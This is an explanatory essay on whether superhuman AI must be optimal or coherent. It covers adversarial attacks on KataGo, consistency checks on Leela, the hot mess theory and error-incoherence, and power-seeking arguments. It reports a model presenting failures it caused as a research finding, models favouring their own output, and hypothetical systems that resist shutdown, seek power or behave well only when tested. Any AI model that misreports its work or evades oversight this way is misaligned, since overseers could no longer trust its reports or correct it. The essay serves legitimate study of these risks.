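*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo could become "human robust", meaning that no opponent can lead it into a losing blunder that a human would avoid. Go should be a favorable case because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only play legal moves, and a person can easily teach a novice to defend a ring of stones.

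KataGo's developers had already begun defending against the attack in December 2022, by starting about one in 1,250 training games from positions with threatened rings. They later raised the share to a few in a thousand. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary, so Tseng and colleagues trained new ones. One used a slightly different ring. Another used no ring and got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training, but the researchers beat the next version with a larger, oblong ring.

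For the second defense, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final program usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not new ones.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
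| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by an adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |

The third defense was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighboring areas of the board, and this might have made rings hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-strength program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against opponents that judge groups the same way may never encounter positions where that method fails.

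KataGo had to learn the defense again for each new variation of the ring, although the variations make almost no difference to a human defender. This suggests that it was learning rules for particular rings instead of the general principle, as one would expect of a system that relies on narrow heuristics.

The defenses made attacks harder. With a search of 4,096 positions, KataGo lost 97.3% of games to the original adversary before the retraining, while the December 2023 version lost 65% to the best new ring attack. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks too expensive to develop. The results above cover KataGo only up to May 2024.

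### Errors without a known answer

An attacker in Go knows an attack worked when it wins the game. In most chess positions, nobody knows the right evaluation, so people can't check a program's estimate directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks instead for pairs of questions whose answers must be logically consistent with each other. For example, a soccer team can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to get through the group stage. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure must be wrong, whatever the team goes on to do.

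The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They set it to search 400 positions, enough for superhuman play. If White and Black swap positions and everything else about the game is equivalent, the player to move should have the same chances. A player's chances also can't change when they make the only legal move, and should hardly change when they make the best one. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change the chances either.

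| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changes by more than 0.05 | Rating changes by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could now checkmate.

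Even someone who can't play chess could use these contradictions to improve Leela's estimates, because averaging two conflicting ratings reduces the average squared error. If the ratings differ by 0.5, the reduction is 0.25² = 0.0625, but if they differ by 0.05, it is only about 0.0006. In 99.6% of the positions where White and Black changed places, the reduction would have been no larger than that. Leela is therefore not strictly efficient even when nobody is attacking it, but this correction would barely improve its estimates in an ordinary position.

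The correction also doubles the computation, and Leela might make better use of the extra computation by searching further. Fluri and colleagues found that eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If this trend continued, reducing them by a factor of a thousand would take about 2,000 to 480,000 times as much search.

Deliberate search finds more of these errors than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions, and found up to nine times as many failures.

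A system can pass a consistency check and still be wrong, because its answers may share the same error. By default, KataGo averages its network's suggested moves over rotated and reflected versions of the board. This removes contradictions between those versions, but a ring of stones is present in all of them, so the attack on it still works. Comparing KataGo's evaluations of the position before and after each move would reveal the error, but often only when the ring is about to be captured.

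### General models on ordinary work

Many tasks people give to general AI models have no rules that define a correct answer. The research organization Epoch AI tests models on its own work and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

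Some errors were easy for people to recognize. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A researcher who saw that many blank answers would probably have checked the limit first.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

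People can predict this preference and correct for it. Suppose a model has to choose between its own draft and a colleague's, and each is better half the time. The model picks its own draft in 90% of the cases where that draft is better, and in 40% of the cases where the colleague's is. When it picks its own, it is right

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69% of the time

When the model picks the colleague's work, it is right 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86% of the time, so someone who knows about the bias should trust the model less when it picks its own.

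More capable models may not lose their preference for their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can increase it.

Epoch's results warrant some caution because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 started producing an acceptable chart on most first tries. If Epoch removes the tasks that models can do, their failures on the remaining tasks are less surprising.

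The models are also not superhuman at Epoch's work. Their errors show that a system can score high on a capabilities index and still be inefficient at ordinary work, but not that a system would still make such errors in a domain where it outperformed every human, as KataGo does in Go.

AI research is another domain where people still have better strategies. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best methods achieved only 15% of the improvement that the paper's method did. The comparison is demanding, since the paper reports a success and many human research projects fail.

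### What it took to find the errors

A defender of efficiency could reply that a computer, not a person, found the flaw in KataGo. Training the second adversary took about six years of computation on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it to analyze games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before them. During those years, even people who knew the program well had no evidence against its efficiency in ordinary games. A long period without visible errors is therefore weak evidence that a system has no errors people could exploit.

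But people needed less help once they knew what to look for. Online players found further kinds of rings, which KataGo's developers added to its training. People also used the method to beat other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People seem to have understood the general idea well enough to adapt it, and they didn't need access to each new program's internals.

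Whether KataGo was efficient before the attack depends on whether "people" includes their computers. Yudkowsky's definition allows either reading. If the question is whether people could ever find an error in a superhuman AI system, it makes sense to include the computers, because people will have them. But people may not have a copy of the system to practice on, and an attack developed on a similar system may not work on it.

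One can also reply that KataGo had no way to learn from its defeats. The copy under attack was fixed, so it kept playing the same way however often it lost, whereas a person who kept losing rings of stones would soon start to protect them. The argument that a superintelligence must be efficient depends on the system correcting the errors it knows about, which this copy of KataGo could not do.

General models can revise their work, but they haven't shown much ability to learn from their errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. The errors of current models are therefore only weak evidence about a future system that could learn from its mistakes.

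Such a system might train adversaries against itself and fix the weaknesses they exposed before anyone else could exploit them. In the nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues, people directed a version of this process. An adversary that was not part of those rounds still beat the final program in most games, after training with less than 5% as much computation. A system that directed its own repairs might look for a wider variety of attacks, but it would have to anticipate the kinds its opponents would try.

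## Whether errors become more consistent as language models grow

KataGo misjudged rings of stones in game after game, so people could plan an attack around the error. Language models also make inconsistent errors, such as answering a question wrongly on one attempt and correctly on the next. A superhuman system may behave like an optimizer with a wrong belief or a wrong goal if its remaining errors are consistent, but it is harder to describe the system as optimizing anything if they vary from one attempt to the next.

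### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He was responding to arguments about AI risk that, in his view, assume a superintelligent system will pursue one goal far more consistently than any human does. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When language models behave unexpectedly, they are seldom pursuing another clear goal, and a small change in the prompt can change what they do.

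To test the theory, he recruited 14 researchers, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, and well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence (one person did two of these tasks). He described coherence to them in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

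Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have meant the same thing by it. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of a crow's actions. The choice of organizations could also produce the pattern by itself. If an organization can become famous by being either clever or single-minded, famous organizations that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated in organizations generally.

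A less coherent agent can also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30. So even if the theory is correct, superhuman systems could still get more and more of what they pursue.

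### Measuring the consistency of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into squared bias and variance, as in the building-cost example, with variance now measuring how much the answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

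error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. But a model can improve in every respect and still get a higher score:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The stronger model has less of both kinds of error, and its total error is an eighth of the weaker model's, but it counts as less coherent. This is because error-incoherence measures how inconsistent a model's errors are, not how many it makes or how far it is from optimal.

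Two equally accurate models can also have very different error-incoherence scores. Suppose each gets 5% of its answers wrong on a test with four options per question. One model always gives the same answer to a given question, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other gets each question right 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Measured by squared error, its error-incoherence is about 97%.

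Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were tested on GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt.

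### Longer reasoning

On every test, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. On GPQA, this relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of different sizes, although the larger ones were more accurate. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

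Critics replied that this doesn't fully remove the effect of the question. A single easy mistake may lead to one wrong answer, while others require several mistakes. Longer attempts would then produce more varied wrong answers, whichever model made them.

When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning doesn't itself make errors less consistent. A long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is having trouble with the problem.

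### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence rose, but this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but the Llama 3 models did not.

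*The Hot Mess of AI* also describes an experiment with small networks that learned to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer's task was to move step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and A determines the shape of the bowl, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's paths and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step. They then let each network take 2,048 steps by itself from 4,096 starting points.

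Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to carry out a long series of steps reliably. The networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance must come from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem.

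*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the most detailed critique, objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability. That kind of bias is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. The critique also argues that the original summary emphasized the wrong results, because in most experiments greater size either made no difference or made errors more consistent. Even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

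The researchers replied that the survey and the imitation experiment, two of their three kinds of evidence, clearly linked higher ability to higher incoherence. But the survey measured opinions, and the imitation networks were tiny. The results for language models support only the weaker claim that larger models' errors don't reliably become more consistent.

### What the word "incoherence" suggests

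The paper originally called its measure "incoherence". According to the critique, readers will wrongly take this to mean confused or self-defeating behavior. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%, even though it would hardly ever fail. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0.

Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they had not studied how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. They changed the term in the paper to "error-incoherence". In their summary of the research, they replaced the statement "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the narrower claim that larger models' errors won't necessarily be more coherent, and they now describe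 the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

They still think the measure is relevant to AI risk. If a nearly perfect model sometimes pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, they would prefer that goal to vary between attempts, because the model would then be less likely to work steadily toward any one goal. They expect failures to look more like industrial accidents. For example, an AI that runs a nuclear plant might get distracted by French poetry.

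The tests can't rule out a model that behaves well while people are measuring it and pursues another goal later, because its consistent error would not appear in the results. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need a known correct answer to measure bias, which limits what they can learn about hidden goals.

The paper's analysis also allows for errors that become more consistent. If the training objective differs from what the developers intended, a model that learns the objective perfectly will do the wrong thing every time, with no variance. The researchers worry that this part of the error would dominate as the other parts shrink, so they recommend more research on objectives that reward the wrong behavior.

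The paper also gives a general reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its current state determines what it is likely to do next, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. The critique responds that almost none write grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do. The rarity of optimizers therefore doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

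### Averaging answers

The researchers also collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. For the two models in the table, averaging 16 independent attempts would give:

Weaker model: 0.30 + 0.10/16 ≈ 0.306

Stronger model: 0.01 + 0.04/16 = 0.0125

This removes 23% of the weaker model's error and 75% of the stronger model's. The stronger model's error-incoherence also falls from 80% to 20%.

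You can't predict the direction of a variable error from a single answer. But anyone who can rerun the model can reduce these errors by averaging its answers, as with the forecaster based on GPT-5.1, so the model is not efficient relative to that person. Averaging does not reduce consistent errors, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings, and correcting those errors requires knowledge of the subject.

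Averaging 16 attempts takes 16 times as much computation, so a bounded-optimal system might still answer only once. Averaging also works better for estimates than for actions because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent acting in the world usually can't start over. For example, an agent that has deleted a file can't average that action with 15 attempts in which it kept the file.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

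A model's choices can be coherent even if its answers to factual questions are unreliable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices.

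Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Their preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The utility they assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

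On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. An agent that maximized that utility would do so every time.

One result points away from coherence. As models grew, their choices between money now and money later fitted a "hyperbolic" pattern better, as human choices often do. Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay):

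$1,000 now: 1,000 / 1 = 1,000

$1,500 in 6 months: 1,500 / 1.6 ≈ 938

The agent takes the $1,000. If both payments are two years further away, it values them at about $294 and $375, so it prefers the $1,500. An agent that kept using this rule would plan to wait for the larger payment and then change its mind as the earlier payment approached. Mazeika and colleagues offered only choices between $1,000 immediately and a later payment, so they didn't test whether models reverse their plans this way.

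### Choices with consequences

When a model is only asked what it prefers, its answer has no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead required 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, to start work on the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. They were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one. A model's preferences can therefore become more coherent without moving closer to what its developers want.

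*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similarly good fit for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus. Utilities fitted to some of their choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others. But the paper also finds a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so a utility function can summarize a model's answers to a questionnaire even if the model doesn't maximize that function when it performs tasks.

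*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no cycles in models' economic choices. Transitivity ranged from 95.7% for a small Qwen 3 model to 100% for OpenAI's frontier models. But the models violated another common assumption, that adding an option to a menu leaves the relative odds of choosing the existing options unchanged.

This violation is less serious than a cycle because sensible preferences can produce it. Suppose you take the car half the time and a red bus half the time. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, you may still take the car half the time and split the rest evenly between the buses. The odds of your taking the car rather than the red bus then change from even to 2 to 1.

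### Ladders that test new choices

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations of each, making a seven-step ladder from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder might run from saving one endangered bird to saving the whole species. The model chooses between a step on the ladder and an outcome that stays the same, such as a new public library. A coherent model should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often with each step up.

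The researchers compared each of 100 ladders with 30 fixed outcomes, which gave 3,000 series of choices per model. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series never fell from one step to the next. When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. The models usually recognized which step was better but didn't consistently apply that judgment when comparing the steps with the fixed outcomes.

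Size didn't reliably help. The table gives the share of series without a fall for three versions of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest:

| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved all three, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

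A series fails the test if it falls even slightly, yet on average a steadily rising or falling curve fitted the choices well (R² = 0.932). A completely flat series passes, so a model can do well by ignoring the differences between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58% of its series showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model. Its score may partly reflect preferences that barely responded to the ladder.

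The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because larger models may have few cycles among widely different outcomes and still make many small reversals among similar ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether those models still make such reversals.

### Several consistent orderings in one model

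Random variation around a single ranking can produce occasional cycles, but not every pattern of choices. If a language model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the standard models of noisy choice require it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this requirement on seven open models.

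The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms and people in the path of a runaway car. In nearly every case, the violations of transitivity were too large to be explained by noise around a single ranking. They remained after the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

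Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent on its own, and use different ones on different attempts. Combining them can produce a cycle, just as a majority vote on a company's board can. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for the car dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for those dilemmas but about three for jokes.

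The extra rankings don't always represent different values. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for city populations, where only one order is correct, so most of those rankings must have contained factual errors.

If this explanation is right, a model might pursue one set of preferences consistently within each conversation, even though its choices vary between conversations and form cycles when the results are combined. To test this, researchers would have to check whether a model keeps the same ranking throughout a long task.

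## How much optimality the argument for AI risk requires

The game programs and language models that researchers have tested are far from optimal. Whether this is a reason to think future systems will be less dangerous depends on how much optimality the arguments for AI risk require. These arguments typically conclude that a capable AI system will seek power, that people won't be able to outplan it, or that we can predict what it will do from its goal alone. The people who make them may assume that the system is optimal, efficient relative to humans, or only better than humans at enough things.

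| Conclusion | If the system is optimal | If it is efficient relative to humans | If it is better than humans at enough things |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will seek power | Yes, if power serves its goal better than anything else it could do | It will reject a harmless plan if people know that seizing power would serve its goal better | Plausible, if it makes plans and understands how power would help |
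| People can't outplan it | Yes, given the same evidence | Yes, by definition | Often, but it may have weaknesses that people can exploit |
| Its goal alone predicts its behavior | No, because its beliefs and options also matter | No, though people can rule out plans they know to be worse | No |

People may be able to defeat a system even if they can't outplan it. An optimal chess player with only a king left loses to any competent amateur who has a king and a queen. Similarly, a system that plans better than everyone could be easy to stop if it has few resources, and vast resources could let a system win despite planning badly.

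### Seeking power without being optimal

The argument that AI systems will seek power is simplest if they are optimal agents. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for many utility functions, strict maximization quickly leads to an interest in controlling everything. This can bring agents into conflict even when their goals seem compatible. Suppose one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each agent has a reason to control anything that might affect the result, including resources that others need.

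Alex Turner and several colleagues studied optimal agents mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and left agents that learn imperfectly to future work. Turner and Tadepalli then showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that many agents that are not optimal also tend to seek power.

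"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" gives an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which going left means death by a ghost and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so an agent that maximizes utility stays alive in the other four. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also stays alive in four of the six, because death has the lowest utility in only two. An agent that picks an outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time.

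Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker "retargetable" if rearranging its settings, for example by swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two of those settings share a rearrangement, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. Staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes open, so most settings lead the decision-maker to choose them.

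The agent does need some competence. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no reward can train it to collect treasure elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game, and developers can probably direct it to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, the tendency to seek power will grow with ability, whether or not any system is close to optimal.

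However, the theorem counts settings without weighting them by how likely developers are to choose each one. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they may train a system not to seize power. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build a system that seeks power over the world.

### When power-seeking predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much people could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts the argument that optimization would force every agent to do so. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. When two options can be ranked this way, an agent with a random utility function is at least as likely to choose the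 one that gives it more power as the one that gives it less.

Many options can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them, after which the other nine are equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, while each of the others has a probability of 1/12. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and all the others 1 would get

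Option A: 1

Option B: 11/12 ≈ 0.92

An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0 would get

Option A: 1/9 ≈ 0.11

Option B: 0.25

The agent that wants to avoid one outcome chooses A, and the agent that wants one outcome chooses B, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goal. Knowing the goal may not be enough, since Leike and Hutter showed that two optimal agents with the same goal and evidence can behave differently if they start with different beliefs.

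The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals favor seeking such power unless the attempt would require large sacrifices or the agent can already expect a very good result without it. But in a world with many powerful actors, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so Tarsney thinks the tendency may have little predictive value. Whether the argument applies therefore depends more on how far a system's abilities exceed everyone else's than on how close the system is to optimal.

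### An argument that assumes much less

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assumes neither optimality nor efficiency in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy, and that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. The model has to predict, roughly as accurately as a person could, what would happen if the system resisted shutdown. The systems don't have to maximize expected utility, plan all the time or have the same goals in every situation.

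A system made of heuristics could meet these conditions. Carlsmith points out that all complex thinking is made of simple steps, so finding simple rules inside a system doesn't show that it can't plan. He imagines four programs that together do a chief executive's work. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and another divides a plan into tasks. No single program aims to increase the company's earnings, but the combination does. A language model that merely writes a business plan on request doesn't meet the conditions, because it doesn't choose its output to achieve a goal.

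Evidence that AI systems make errors does little to weaken this argument, but the argument also supports a more limited conclusion. Such a system would have a reason to seek power, but might do so in ways that people could detect and stop. Carlsmith also thinks that vague concepts such as planning are one of the most likely reasons arguments of this kind would mislead.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on efficiency

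Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment on Arbital's article about efficiency. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on epistemic efficiency, which he interprets roughly as being "smarter in every way" than humans. People usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. He doesn't think the safety problem or a system's economic value changes qualitatively when the system passes humans in the last remaining ability. Only the difficulty for humans of doing anything useful changes at that point. He concludes that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people care about but necessary for almost none of them.

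Christiano adds that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, he is willing to assume that a system is efficient relative to an average college graduate. One reason may be that such a system wouldn't misunderstand an instruction in a way a graduate could foresee. A system that was brilliant at hacking but poor at understanding what people want could be harder to make safe than one good at both.

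Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and game programs. Efficiency also distinguishes superintelligence from corporations, and is a short rebuttal to the claim that a very capable AI would follow a plan that a person can easily improve on. But he granted that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

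He defended its importance by saying that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess. KataGo is a counterexample, because it is superhuman at Go but not efficient relative to people who know how to attack its rings of stones. One could call KataGo efficient in a narrower domain, such as games against people who don't know the attack, but even a weak program would be efficient in some domains that narrow.

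The choice of assumption matters for people who design defenses. An efficient system will get around a security measure if people can think of a way for it to do so. A system that is only better than people at enough things may overlook that way. But nobody can rely on such an oversight without knowing what the system overlooks, and people used KataGo for years before anyone found its weakness.

### How much protection incoherence gives

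Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory suggests a different kind of weakness. If more intelligent systems are less coherent, they will waste more of their ability. But by his rough formula, total capability times the coherent fraction, they can still become more effective. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1, all of it applied coherently, and each doubling of capability cuts the coherent fraction by 20%. After ten doublings, it has

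Total capability: 2^10 = 1,024

Coherent fraction: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

Effective capability: 1,024 × 0.107 ≈ 110

The new system wastes almost 90% of its capability and is still 110 times as effective as the original. Effective capability would stop growing only if each doubling of capability cut the coherent fraction by at least half. Sohl-Dickstein's survey only ranked entities, so it can't show how fast that fraction falls. He recommends measuring effective capability in experiments.

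He nonetheless expects accidents to be more likely than a superhuman system that consistently pursues a harmful goal. He also thinks an incoherent system would give more warning, because its incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a coherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until its interests and ours diverged. Carlsmith's distinction between accidents and power-seeking shows why the kind of failure would matter. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup, whereas a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it.

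Testing may not give much warning if the dangerous behavior is rare. Suppose a model pursues a harmful goal in one of every 10,000 runs. A thousand test runs would have about a 90% chance of missing this (0.9999^1000), but a million runs in ordinary use would include about 100 cases. The model would be inconsistent between runs, but each of those 100 runs could be dangerous if the model kept the same goal until the run ended.

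### Replies to the hot mess theory

In a forum discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern rewrote its argument from an amoeba's point of view. An amoeba might argue that humans are too incoherent to threaten it, but a person can kill amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence in the essay's survey, yet it passes laws that everyone has to follow.

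Gwern describes Sohl-Dickstein as assuming that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's actual claim was weaker, since he warned about accidents and accepted that effectiveness could rise as coherence fell. But Gwern points out that existing estimates of a system's power may already include the effects of incoherence. For example, if researchers measure how many tasks a system completes, every task it abandons halfway already lowers its score, so reducing the estimate again for incoherence would count the same weakness twice.

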